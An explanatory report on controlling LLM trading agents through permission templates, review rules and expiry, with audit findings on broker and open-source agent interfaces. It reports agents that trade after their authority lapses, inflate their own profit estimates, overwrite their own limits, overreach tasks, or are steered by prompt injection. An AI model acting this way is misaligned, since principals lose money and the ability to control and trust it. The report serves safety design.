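The threshold barely reduced the loss. Putting more money on the largest edges made the loss five times worse, because some of the agent's most confident forecasts were badly wrong. The risk checks, which rejected trades for reasons such as old data, low confidence or too few buyers and sellers, helped more than the threshold. The one positive result could be luck because there were so few trades, and Wang and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

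### Old quotes and better-informed sellers

The correction assumes that errors are random. In a market, other people's choices also determine which orders go through, and those choices tend to leave the agent with the bad ones, which economists call adverse selection. Thaler (1988) describes the related "winner's curse" in auctions, where the company that wins a tract of land is often the one whose expert most overestimated the land's value.

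An offer may look cheap because the seller knows something the agent does not. Suppose a share is offered at $48 and the agent values it at $48.60, a profit of 1.25%. Most sellers need cash, but a few know of bad news that makes the share worth $42. The agent gains $0.60 from an ordinary seller and loses $6 to an informed one, so the purchase loses money on average if more than one seller in eleven is informed. The agent's valuation may be reasonable given what it knows, and the order passes the profit threshold whether or not the seller is informed.

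The agent's own orders can also become out of date. Suppose it leaves an order to buy at $48 because it thinks the share is worth $48.50. News then arrives that makes the share worth either $49.50 or $47.50, with equal probability. If the news is good, nobody sells to the agent at $48. If it is bad, other traders sell to the agent at once and it loses 50 cents a share. The agent therefore loses money every time its order goes through, even though its estimate of $48.50 was right on average.

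In fast markets, specialised firms compete to trade against outdated prices. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) blame this on exchanges that process orders continuously, one at a time, and propose auctions at short intervals instead, for example every tenth of a second. In the 2013 version of the paper, they used exchange data to show that prices which move together over periods a person would notice stop doing so over very short ones. As a result, one price can briefly look wrong compared with another.

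A language-model agent is far too slow to profit from such moments. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, studied messages sent to a stock exchange, including failed attempts to trade. They found about one race a minute for each share in the FTSE 100, an index of large companies listed in London. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms accounted for over 80% of wins and losses. The automatic check that Uchibeke timed at 53 milliseconds takes more than 5,000 times as long as such a race, excluding the model's own processing time.

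The average race was worth about half a tick, which is the smallest step by which a price can change. For a $48 share with a one-cent tick, half a tick is about 0.01% of the price. An agent that sees an apparent pricing error of 1% is therefore probably looking at old or faulty data, or at an offer that faster traders have already rejected. This argument is weaker for slower opportunities, because an agent that reads a long company report carefully may notice something that the fastest firms did not look for.

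### Rare losses

Even an accurate expected profit does not measure how bad the worst outcome is. The put spread in the example above gains $100 or loses at most $400. If the chance of the full loss is 10% and the agent keeps the $100 otherwise, the expected profit is $90 − $40 = $50. Suppose the agent instead sells an uncovered put on a steadier company's shares. It has a 99% chance of gaining $100 and a 1% chance of losing $4,900 because the share falls to $50. The expected profit is $99 − $49, again $50, so both trades pass a $40 threshold.

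A small mistake about the probability of a loss also matters much more for the uncovered put. If that probability is two percentage points higher than the agent thinks, the expected profit falls from $50 to $40 for the spread and from $50 to −$50 for the uncovered put. The agent may not discover the mistake for a long time. With a 3% chance of a loss on each trade, it has about a 22% chance of completing 50 independent trades without a loss.

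One remedy is to compare the expected profit with the worst-case loss. The spread has an expected profit of $50 and a worst-case loss of $400, a ratio of 12.5%. The uncovered put has the same expected profit but would lose $9,900 if the share became worthless, so its ratio is about 0.5%. A rule that required at least 5% would accept the spread and reject the put. For shares bought with cash, the order's value is also the worst-case loss, so the 1% threshold in the example template already works this way, but it would have to change for options.

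A threshold should also account for time, since 1% in a day is worth more than 1% in six months if the money is tied up until the agent sells. Wang and colleagues rank trades by expected return per 30 days. A contract expected to return 4% in six days scores 20%, and one expected to return 10% in 60 days scores 5%. The ranking favours quick trades and assumes that the agent will soon find another good use for the money.

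### An agent that supplies its own estimate

If the agent computes the expected profit, it can pass the threshold by reporting a large enough number. An agent that adds half a percentage point to every estimate effectively lowers a 1% threshold to 0.5%. It may overestimate without intending to deceive anyone, because it is overconfident or has learned that requests with high estimates go through. An attacker could also use a prompt injection to raise the figure.

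*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves a similar result for an agent that uses its own confidence to decide whether to ask a person. Any constant bias in that confidence raises the expected loss, and a larger bias raises it more. The principal can subtract a bias that is known and steady, but this does not help against an agent that adjusts its estimate to whatever threshold applies.

The principal can detect overestimation fairly easily from the record of requests and results. Suppose the result of each trade varies by about 2% around its true expectation. In the earlier example, the estimates of orders that passed averaged 1.57%, while their true expected profits averaged 0.15%. Over 20 independent trades, the average result has a standard error of about 0.45%, so a gap of 1.42 points would stand out. However, the principal would need around 700 trades to distinguish a true profit of 0.15% from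 zero, and the example template allows only about 200 purchases before it expires. Trades made on the same day also tend to gain or lose together, so both tests need more trades than these figures suggest.

The stronger remedy is for a separate program to compute the expected profit. It takes prices from the broker, rejects any that are more than a few seconds old, subtracts all costs and applies the correction for estimation error. For arbitrage, this means the agent cannot influence the figure. For a trade based on a forecast, the principal can follow the advice in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* and take the prediction from a tested signal outside the model, while the agent only carries out the trades.

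A second language model is a weaker check than it appears, because both models may make the same mistake. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), ten agents bet only when their stated confidence was above the market price. They were all right or all wrong much more often than independent forecasters would be. A shared false belief can also push several orders over the threshold on the same day.

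The template should also have an upper limit on expected profit. Under the normal distribution, a higher estimate always implies a better trade, but that model leaves out errors such as broken price feeds and misplaced decimal points. If the feed shows a $48 share at $4.80, the apparent profit is 900%. In the earlier example, fewer than one genuine estimate in 10,000 would exceed 4%. If one estimate in 1,000 comes from faulty data, and half of these exceed 4%, then about 85% of all estimates above 4% are faulty. The program should escalate these orders to a person instead of sending them to the broker. A few will be real opportunities, and the principal will lose some of those during the review.

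### When skipping review pays

Suppose an order has passed every check. The principal can let the agent act at once or have a person review the order first. Let

- p be the chance that the order is bad in a way that review would stop
- L be the loss from a bad order
- G be the profit from a good order
- s be the share of G that remains after the wait
- c be the cost of the review

If the agent acts at once, the average result is (1 − p)G − pL. If a person reviews the order, the bad ones never go through, but the good ones earn less and the review costs money, so the average result is (1 − p)sG − c. Acting at once is better when

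(1 − p)(1 − s)G + c > pL

The left side is what review costs, counting the profit that disappears during the wait. The right side is the loss that review prevents.

If a good order makes $40 when placed immediately but loses three quarters of that during the wait, a review costs $2, and the chance of a bad order is 2%, then the left side is 0.98 × 0.75 × 40 + 2 = $31.40.

| Loss from a bad order | Loss that review prevents, on average | Average result if the agent acts at once | Average result with review |
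|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $10 | $29.20 | $7.80 |
| $2,000 | $40 | −$0.80 | $7.80 |

A template is clearly better if the loss is $500, but review is better if it is $2,000. The two are equally good at a loss of $1,570, which gives the principal another reason to limit the size of orders the agent may place alone.

Almost all of the case for acting at once comes from the profit lost by waiting. *Act or Escalate?* considers only the cost of review (c) and the cost of an error (L), and concludes that an agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. If review costs $2 and an error costs $500, the agent should ask when the chance of an error is above 0.4%. When the profit lost by waiting is included, the agent should act alone up to an error rate of about 6%.

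A faster reviewer can therefore change whether review is worthwhile. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) assigns a cost to each period that a task waits for a person. In a market, that cost depends on how quickly the profit disappears. If half of the remaining profit disappears every ten minutes, a 20-minute wait leaves a quarter, as in the example. A five-minute wait leaves 71%, and the loss at which review becomes worthwhile falls from $1,570 to about $670. For an investment that keeps 90% of its profit during the wait, review is worthwhile even with a loss of $500.

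The calculation relies on G, which may be an overestimate. With a loss of $500, review is the better choice if a good order really earns less than about $11 instead of $40. An inflated estimate can therefore get an order past the threshold and also make review look too expensive.

The formula also assumes that reviewers never block a good order. If they wrongly block one in ten, the left side rises only to $32.40, because most of the profit is already gone by the time they decide. The same error rate matters more in a slow market with s = 0.9, where it raises the left side from $5.90 to about $9.40, almost enough to justify skipping review when the loss is $500.

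Reviewers also let bad orders through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers who disagree with one another and become less reliable as they receive more requests. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) includes the reviewer's reliability in its rule, so an agent escalates less readily to an unreliable reviewer. If reviewers catch only half the bad orders in the $2,000 example, review prevents $20 of loss per order on average and costs $31.40, so acting at once is better. But the agent shouldn't place these orders at all, because they lose about $0.80 each on average without review and $12.20 with it. The inequality only compares two ways of trading, so the principal must also check that the better one makes a profit.

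More review is justified when one error can lead to others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) finds that if every action carries the same expected harm, the cheapest policy is to review all of them or none, depending on whether that harm exceeds the cost of review. If unreviewed errors lead to further errors, reviewing only some actions may be cheapest. A trading agent might place five orders because of one false belief about a company. If each would lose $500, reviewing the first order could prevent a loss of $2,500. At a 2% chance of error, the review would save $50 on average, which is more than its cost of $31.40. The principal could therefore require approval for the first purchase of each company's shares and let the agent make later ones alone.

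The hardest number to estimate is p. Review becomes worthwhile when p reaches 6% for a $500 loss, or about 1.6% for a $2,000 loss. If a person reviews every order at first and finds no bad ones, the principal needs about 50 orders to be 95% confident that p is below 6%, and almost 190 to be equally confident that it is below 1.6%. Both figures assume that the orders are independent and that the reviewer would have noticed a bad one.

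## Risks of a permission that stays in force

If a person reviews 190 orders and finds none bad, that is good evidence about how the agent traded in the weeks it placed them. The example template then lets the agent trade alone for 30 days, during which the market may behave differently and the principal's plans may change. The calculations so far assume that the permission still suits the circumstances when the agent uses it.

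### The gap between permission and action

*Problem Statement* (Yossif, 2026), a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, separates the moment when a person grants permission within certain limits from the later moment when the agent acts and the person is deliberately absent. One grant may cover thousands of actions.

The agent sends orders to the broker with valid credentials, such as a password or an access token. These show that somebody once gave the agent authority to trade, but not that a particular order falls within that authority. A broker that checks only the credentials would accept an order for 40,000 shares as readily as one for 40. Yossif wants any solution to tie each action to the limits the person signed, and to refuse the action if nobody can verify the match. Yossif's draft does not propose a mechanism, and no IETF working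 group has adopted it.

The pre-trade check described earlier closes much of this gap, because it compares every order with the template. However, an order can satisfy limits that the principal set on 1 March and still be unwanted on 20 March. Bucci, Caballero and Karp concentrate on this problem in *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, a working draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. They argue that authority should end when the reason for it ends, whatever the expiry date. They call it "ghost execution" when an agent continues to act with valid credentials after its purpose has gone. For example, if a principal set up the template to save for a house and bought the house on day 12, every later order within its limits would still pass the check.

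Similar failures have occurred in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security flaws that the makers of three AI agent products had fixed. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered. In the other five, an approval survived a change that should have ended it. In one case, a user approved a script, the script's content changed, and the agent could run the new version under the old approval. In another, an action waited in a queue while the policy became stricter, and then ran anyway. None of the three products is a trading system, and the collection does not show how common such flaws are.

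### What can change

The market may become more volatile. If the shares on the list usually move by about 1% a day, an agent that holds the full $5,000 typically gains or loses $50 a day. If they start to move by 4% a day, it typically gains or loses $200, even though the cap on holdings has not changed. The profit threshold may also become less strict in effect, because forecasts tend to be worse in unusual markets. With the figures used earlier, if the typical forecast error doubles from 0.5% to 1%, the true expected profit on a trade estimated to make 1% falls from 0.40% to 0.04%.

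The principal's finances may change. In a $50,000 account, the $5,000 cap lets the agent invest up to a tenth of the money. If the principal withdraws $40,000, the same cap lets it invest half of what is left. A cap of $5,000 or 10% of the account, whichever is lower, would automatically fall to $1,000. But no formula can account for the principal now needing the money in June or no longer wanting to own tobacco companies.

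The principal may also become unable to use their right to withdraw the template, for example if they are unconscious in hospital. Bucci and colleagues distinguish principals who are available, briefly away, impaired, unresponsive or permanently incapacitated, and propose that authority pass to a person named in advance if the principal stops responding. They leave open who decides which state applies. This question is difficult because software that judged a healthy principal to be impaired would take away their control of their own account.

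A data source can change while keeping the same name. A price feed might switch from live prices to prices 15 minutes old, or a company might split each share into ten, which would look to the agent like the misplaced decimal point described earlier. The upper limit on expected profit would catch the split, but it would miss a news service that became less careful, because the agent's forecasts would get worse while the numbers stayed plausible.

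The model and its instructions may change too. If a new version of the model is more biased towards large orders, with b in the earlier calculation rising from 0.2 to 0.3, the best limit per order falls from $2,000 to $1,750. An agent can also change while its model stays the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that revises its memory and learns a new way to place orders. Earlier test results, though still accurate for the old agent, may no longer justify giving the changed agent the same authority.

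Finally, the principal may grant other permissions that increase the possible loss. The example template relies on the cash in the account to limit the worst-case loss. Suppose the principal later lets the agent move up to $5,000 a week from a savings account to keep the brokerage account funded. Over four weeks, this puts another $20,000 at risk, even though neither permission looks dangerous alone. The software therefore has to calculate the worst-case loss for all the agent's permissions together.

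### Whether the agent notices

Santos-Grueiro tested whether language models notice that their authority has lapsed. The instructions allowed each model to make a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. During the task, the approval or a condition behind it stopped holding. In some runs the model received no signal, in some it received a notice, and in others it had a tool for checking the current status. The table counts the runs in which the model completed the task without authority. Each count is out of 36, except where the table gives another total because the provider of Claude Fable 5 refused some requests.

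| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

In many of the runs without a signal, the model could not have discovered the change. But in 14 of them its ordinary tools could have revealed it, and GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in eight of these. Most models also made little use of the status tool. A notice worked well for the three strongest models, but only if it arrived before they acted. The principal should therefore tell the agent about changes and also have separate software check the permission when the agent acts.

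Good results can hide the fact that an agent acted after its permission was withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro also tested three customer-service tasks from an existing benchmark, withdrawing permission just before the first change. Four of the five models made the unauthorised changes in every run, and the benchmark's official scorer gave them full marks because it checked only the final database. A principal who judges an agent only by its profits could miss unauthorised trades in the same way.

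### Manipulated inputs

A standing permission also gives an attacker more time to exploit it. A false news item can lead an agent to place an order that satisfies every condition. Bucci and colleagues point out that in such cases the agent takes an invalid action under valid authority. The record shows an ordinary permitted purchase, so an auditor who checks only for broken limits will miss the problem.

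The limits still restrict the damage. The most useful here are limits that do not depend on the agent's forecast, such as a short list of permitted shares and a cumulative loss cap.

Shajari suggests that software should also monitor the agent's behaviour. If untrusted text appeared to be influencing its decisions, the agent would lose the right to trade alone and could only propose orders. He did not test this part of his design. He also warns against treating all odd behaviour as a failure, since an agent may have good reasons to change its mind.

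An agent can do more than its principal wanted even when no attacker is involved. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, several participants described agents that did more than the task required while staying inside the workspace they had permission to use. Similarly, a trading agent might place all ten of its permitted daily orders just because the limit allows it.

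### Many agents acting alike

A limit that protects one investor can harm a market in which thousands of investors use it. Suppose 10,000 people use the same product, with the example template and a $300 loss cap, and each of their agents holds $5,000 of the same share. Together the agents hold $50 million of it. If the price falls by 6%, each account has lost $300 and all the agents try to sell at once. If people normally trade $100 million of the share in a day, the agents' orders equal half a day's trading. The price then falls further, and most accounts lose more than $300.

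The shares may fall for different reasons in different accounts. Agents built on the same model may also misread the same news, as the ten agents did in the prediction market study described earlier.

The Bank of England has repeatedly warned about the risks of AI in the financial system. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) covered the subject, and GlobalCapital's *Bank of England highlights risks of AI, but keeps being 'reactive'* summed up the Bank's concern as correlated behaviour. By March 2026, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee expected risks from AI to increase, "potentially rapidly". It asked for further work on agents in payments and financial markets, according to the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). In April, Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reported that the Bank's tests would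 focus on herding, in which many traders do the same thing, because this could make a sell-off worse.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility in a crisis. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* also reports that the Bank is studying herding with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, and that possible responses include market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches. EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026) reports that Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve raised the same concern in November about traders who rely on a few models trained on overlapping data. The Bank's committee repeated its warning that month, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial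 AI* (2026).

These are warnings about what could happen, and Breeden said that investors still mostly use AI for lower-risk work such as research. One principal can do little about the risk, because the template contains no information about other people's agents. But a company that runs agents for many customers could cap their combined orders in each share and set different accounts to sell at different losses. Only exchanges and regulators could limit agents from different companies.

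### An agent that widens its own template

If the agent can edit the file that holds its limits, it can raise its own $2,000 limit to $20,000, and later orders up to that amount will pass. The principal can prevent this by keeping the template where the agent has no access and requiring a separate login for any change. These protections also have to cover less obvious changes, such as adding a share to the list, replacing the price feed or resetting the count of losses. An agent may look for such a route without hostile intent. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents try other ways to complete a task after a refusal.

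An agent should not gain new authority when it gains new abilities. In one of Shajari's tests, the software refused an order for options because the permission covered only shares. It also refused a new kind of trade because nobody had explicitly authorised it. His rules also apply to abilities that an agent learns, but he did not test that case.

An automatic reward for good results can let an agent widen its template indirectly. Suppose a template allows options and doubles the agent's limit after 20 profitable trades in a row. An agent that sells uncovered puts, each with a 3% chance of a large loss, has about a 54% chance of reaching the higher limit, even though it has shown only that it makes trades with a small chance of a large loss.

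Shajari separates the maximum authority the principal has allowed from the authority in force at a given time. Software may lower the current authority when conditions worsen and restore it when they improve, but only the principal may raise the maximum. This division is sensible, provided that the agent does not supply the evidence the software uses to restore the agent's authority.

### Expiry and renewal

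A shorter expiry reduces the time for which an outdated permission can do harm. If an unnoticed change is equally likely on any day, the agent keeps trading after it for half the template's term on average. That is about ten trading days for the example template and two and a half for a one-week version. If the agent wastes $60 a day on trading costs, as in the earlier example, it loses an average of $600 after the change under the example template and $150 under the one-week version.

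But a template's expiry date stays the same whatever happens in the meantime. Bucci and colleagues describe expiry as a practical control that does not remove the need to end a permission when its justification ends. A one-week template can be out of date by the first afternoon, and a 30-day one may remain suitable throughout. The principal can therefore attach conditions that the software checks before each order and at renewal. The following would suit the example template.

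| What may change | Condition | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Market | The listed shares move by less than 2% a day on average | A person must approve each purchase |
| Principal's wealth | The account is worth at least $50,000 | The cap on holdings falls to 10% of the account |
| Principal's availability | The principal has responded to a message in the past week | Purchases stop |
| Data | Prices are less than five seconds old and match the broker's | Purchases stop until the feed recovers |
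| Model | The model and instructions are the versions the principal tested | A person must approve each purchase |
| Other permissions | The agent has received no new permission that affects the account | Purchases stop until the principal reviews both permissions |

The conditions that restore human approval act as circuit breakers. A warning sign can trigger them before the account loses money, whereas a loss cap takes effect only after a loss.

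Shajari tested this approach with a simulated change from normal to unfamiliar market conditions. The agent could at first place live orders of up to $10,000. After the change, it could only propose practice orders of up to $1,000, although its model, instructions and credentials had not changed. When normal conditions returned, the software restored the earlier authority. In a separate test of two policies, the more risk-tolerant one still allowed live orders of up to $5,000 after the same change. The right limit therefore depends on how much risk the principal accepts as well as on the evidence about the market.

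The software also correctly ignored a change to a dashboard's colour theme. But it could separate relevant changes from irrelevant ones only because Shajari had specified what the permission depended on. Such conditions do not protect against a change that nobody thought to list.

Expiry can itself cause a problem if the agent still holds shares, say $5,000 worth, when the template ends. The agent can no longer sell them, and there may be nobody watching them. The right to sell should therefore last longer than the right to buy, or the principal should explicitly take over the holdings.

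### Withdrawal and queued orders

A withdrawal or a lower limit should also affect orders that have passed the check but not yet reached the broker. Shajari's system, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), does this with version numbers. In his example, the software approves an order under version 41 of the agent's authority and places it in a queue. New evidence then lowers the trading limit, and the current version becomes 42. When the order leaves the queue, the software compares the two numbers and refuses the order.

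Suppose an order for $1,920 is queued under version 41 of a template, and version 42 then lowers the limit from $2,000 to $1,000. A program that treated the queued order as already approved would send it to the broker. A version check stops the order because its version is out of date, without working out which limit changed. The check would also stop a $500 order from version 41, but that order could then pass a complete new check under version 42. A queued sale needs this new check quickly, because the principal is exposed to a falling price while the order waits.

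Shajari tested ACCA only with a simulated broker. In the test, an order approved under version 1 arrived when the current version was 2, and the software refused the order before contacting the broker. The test presented the old order directly, not through a queue.

*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) reports tests of 112 scripted actions whose authority had expired, changed or become impossible to confirm. A system that relied on the original approval refused none of them, while one that rechecked its authority before each sensitive step refused all 112. The second system also let legitimate work continue in all 32 recovery tests, 16 of which first required fresh information. These were local tests without real payments.

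Neither system can recall a completed order. Bucci and Lu, in *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, note that a withdrawal of permission and an action may always occur at the same moment, so the rules should state whether an action already under way may finish. In the example template, the software asks the broker to cancel open purchase orders, but some may go through before the request arrives. The principal can limit this exposure by capping the total value of open orders.

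The delay can be longer if the checking program and the broker keep separate records. In one design that Santos-Grueiro describes, the approval service issues a single-use pass for one exact action. The pass stays valid for a short time even if the principal withdraws the permission. If the pass lasts five seconds and each clock may be wrong by a tenth of a second, the action could occur up to 5.2 seconds after the service issued the pass. A shorter time limit reduces this risk but causes more valid orders to fail when the network is slow.

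### When renewal becomes a habit

The main argument against short permissions is that frequent renewals can bring back the approval fatigue described earlier. A principal with ten templates would face about 120 renewals a year if each permission lasted 30 days, and 520 if each lasted a week. Bucci and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests grant broad authority so that the interruptions stop. Breeden has said that human involvement in every agent action is unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

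Most of the evidence comes from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that, over time, people reviewing code written by AI agents approved more of it and wrote 28% fewer comments. Those whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests that they were checking less carefully. The study could not fully rule out that some of them had good reason to trust the agents more. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* likewise described clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure.

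*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, sometimes to avoid hundreds of approval prompts in a session. In 31 reports, the prompt showed a technical command instead of its effect, so the user could not make an informed choice.

However, approvals catch some mistakes that advance rules miss. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) randomly assigned people to approve an agent's actions individually or to write a policy in advance, among other arrangements. In the initial sample, the policies blocked 25 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the task required) than individual approval did. Only 16 people in that sample wrote policies, so the true difference could be about 10 to 40 points. Individual approval was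 also unreliable, as people approved 40% of the overreaching actions they saw.

These results favour fewer, more informative renewals. Software can check prices, versions and account values before every order, so the principal needs to make a decision only when a condition fails or the 30 days end. The renewal request should show what has changed since the last grant, the agent's actual profits beside its forecasts, and the worst-case loss in dollars if the principal agrees. If the principal does not answer, the agent should lose the right to buy but keep the right to sell.

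## What brokers and wallets let agents do

Brokers and makers of crypto wallets already sell products with some of the controls described above. Their help pages and published code show how they designed these products, but not how agents behave in use, how many customers turn the controls on, or whether the controls can withstand an attack.

The most detailed evidence of this kind is Wang and Saxena's October 2026 audit of options-trading agents, which is the source of the put-spread example.

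### How the audit chose and scored systems

Wang and Saxena first searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found 765 separate projects in six searches. An automatic filter kept the 468 that mentioned options as well as language models or agents. The researchers read these and kept the 215 in which a language model makes, proposes or can block decisions about options, or in which the software gives such a model access to a broker. Of the projects they rejected after reading, 114 were not trading systems, 52 traded options without a language model in the decision, and 46 were copies of other projects.

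They scored 26 systems in depth, 12 of which came from brokers' documents, academic papers and other searches. Of the systems they found, they included every broker interface, every academic system and every eligible open-source project with at least 20 stars (user bookmarks, a rough sign of popularity). They chose the other nine, all less popular open-source projects, to cover a variety of designs.

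Each system was scored on 18 safeguards. Seven guard against honest mistakes, for example by calculating the maximum loss before an order. The other eleven guard against attackers, for example by checking where a news item came from. A safeguard counted as full only if it was enforced outside the model, and as partial if it was optional, if the agent could bypass it, or if it relied on the model to follow an instruction.

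Wang and Saxena also recorded the most freedom that each system's documented settings allow, so a cautious customer may run a much safer version of the same product.

### What the audit found

| Group | Systems | Can place orders | No mandatory human step | Can reach unlimited loss | Pre-trade limit outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Academic systems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
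| Open source, at least 20 stars | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Open source, chosen for variety | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Total | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

Seventeen systems can trade with no mandatory human step. Ten of them have no approval step, and the other seven have one that the agent can complete itself, that is off by default, or that a documented setting removes. Three systems require a person to approve every order, whatever the settings. In the remaining two that can place orders, ordinary code proposes each trade and the model can only veto it.

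Wang and Saxena count ten systems with a pre-trade limit, but probably fewer have numerical caps, because the count includes mandatory approval by a person. Four of the ten are among the 13 systems that can reach unlimited loss, and the paper describes their controls as caps on order size. According to its notes on the individual systems, however, the control in three of the four is a person's approval. For the fourth, the interface of the broker tastytrade, the notes mention only a check that the agent can complete itself.

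Only four of the 22 systems calculate a maximum loss and enforce it before an order. Two are the interfaces of Robinhood and Alpaca, brokers that do not let agents sell uncovered options.

None of the 26 systems authenticates the sources of the text it reads, and none checks market data against an independent feed. Of the 22 that can place orders, 20 do not fully enforce any of the seven input safeguards. A manipulated order therefore goes through if it is small enough.

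The audit gives an example of such an order. The price of an option depends partly on how much traders expect the share to move, which is called implied volatility. Suppose an agent buys a 30-day call just before a company's announcement, when implied volatility is 80%. If implied volatility drops to 25% afterwards, the agent loses money unless the share rises by more than 8.7%. An attacker who convinces the agent that options are cheap at 80% can therefore cost the account money even if the agent correctly predicts that the share will rise. A ban on uncovered options would not prevent this, and a person approving the order cannot easily check the volatility figure against a price chart.

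Some systems' limits fail in simpler ways. Webull's software has limits on the value and quantity of orders, but the code that checks option orders never uses them. In OpenProphet, an open-source project, the agent can overwrite its own limits with a single command. In tasty-agent, another open-source project, the only rule that requires confirmation is in the model's instructions, so a prompt injection could override it.

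### How far the counts can be trusted

One person scored the first systems. Wang and Saxena used a language model to help score the 13 they added later and to recheck the most important scores. No second person scored the systems independently, so nobody knows how often another reader would have disagreed, particularly about whether a safeguard was full or partial.

The nine systems chosen for variety cannot be used to estimate how common any feature is. Eleven of the other 17 systems can reach unlimited loss, a higher share than in the full sample. The nine also include six of the ten systems with a pre-trade limit, so the full sample makes such limits look more common than they are.

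Errors in the documents could skew the results in either direction. A safeguard that a broker uses but does not document counts as absent, and one that a customer has switched off counts as present. The audit leaves out the private systems of trading firms. Wang and Saxena found no public report of a real loss caused by an autonomous options agent, so their figures describe what could happen under the documented designs.

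### The eight broker interfaces

| Interface | Approval of each order | Worst loss with options | Full safeguards, of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OKX | None | Unlimited | 0 |
| Public | None | Unlimited | 0 |
| Webull | None | Unlimited | 0 |
| tastytrade | A check the agent can complete itself | Unlimited | 3 |
| Interactive Brokers | Always by the customer | Unlimited | 1 |
| TradeStation | Always by the customer | Unlimited | 1 |
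| Alpaca | None | Limited | 1 |
| Robinhood | A review that the agent or customer can skip | Limited | 3 |

A limited loss can still be large. Alpaca lets an agent sell a put if the account holds enough cash to buy the shares. If the shares become worthless, the account loses as much as it would with the uncovered put described earlier. But here the account already holds the money, so the customer cannot end up in debt to the broker.

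Mandatory approval does not limit the size of a loss either. Agents at Interactive Brokers and TradeStation can draft any order the customer's account allows, which may include uncovered calls. If an agent drafts a put spread without its protective put, the customer sees what looks like a routine order that brings in money. Wang and Saxena recommend that the broker send the confirmation through a channel the agent does not control, tie it to the exact order, and show the maximum loss. At tastytrade, the agent instead requests a code from a trial run of the order and must use it within 60 seconds. This catches an agent that changes the order by accident, but a manipulated agent can request a code for the harmful order.

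The broker's rules can matter more than the agent's code. The open-source program schwab-mcp lets an agent sell options without checking that the account can cover them, so its losses are limited only by what the broker allows for that account. Alpaca bans uncovered options, which limits the losses of agents that trade through it even if their code is careless. Of the 215 eligible projects, 136 name Alpaca, mostly because of a programming contest around the end of August 2026 in which every entry had to trade options.

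Wang and Saxena therefore propose that brokers approve agents for options trading separately from the agents' owners. Brokers now decide which options a customer may trade based on that person's experience and finances, which provide no information about the software that will place the orders. A separate approval level for agents that excludes selling uncovered options would remove the risk of unlimited loss from six of the eight interfaces without any change to the agents.

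The safest designs in the audit have few users. Two systems tie for the most full safeguards, with eight each, but one has no stars and the other has three. Openalgo, the most popular open-source project in the sample with 2,722 stars, has two full safeguards.

### Robinhood's agent accounts

Robinhood, a US broker with about 27 million funded customers, opened its platform to outside agents in May 2026, according to Axios' *Robinhood launches AI stock trading and credit card* (2026). Customers connect an agent through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI agents use other companies' software. At first, the agents could trade only shares. In September, Robinhood added agents to its own app. The customer chooses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions in plain English, according to Roberts' *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*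 (2026).

The comparison site Finder reports that about 200,000 customers have opened agent accounts and that their trades total more than $1.6 billion. That is about $8,000 per account.

The following table sets Robinhood's controls beside the parts of the example template.

| Part of the template | Robinhood's control |
|---|---|
| Kind of action | Trades in shares, options and cryptocurrency; no futures |
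| Account | A separate account that the customer funds |
| Per-action limit | For in-app agents, a limit set by the customer on how much the agent trades at a time |
| Cap on the total | The money in the separate account |
| Approval | In-app agents: on by default. Outside agents: not yet available to every customer |
| Withdrawal | The customer can pause or disconnect the agent at any time |
| Record | An activity feed and a notification of every trade |

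The controls that Robinhood advertises do not include a list of permitted shares, a maximum number of orders, a profit threshold or an expiry date. A customer can write such conditions into the agent's instructions, but then they hold only if the model follows them.

Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* suggests telling an agent to buy $100 of a share every time its price falls by 2% or more in a day. This is a small template in ordinary language, with a trigger, an asset and an amount, but it has no expiry date or cap on total spending. The phrase "every time" is also unclear. If the price falls by 2%, recovers slightly and falls again the same afternoon, one agent might buy once and another several times. If the share declines for weeks, the agent keeps buying until the account runs out of money, so the customer's deposit is the only firm limit on spending.

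An outside agent can trade only in the separate account, but it can read the balances, positions, order history and account numbers of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. An attacker who manipulated the agent could not use it to spend the customer's other savings, but might get it to reveal how large they are.

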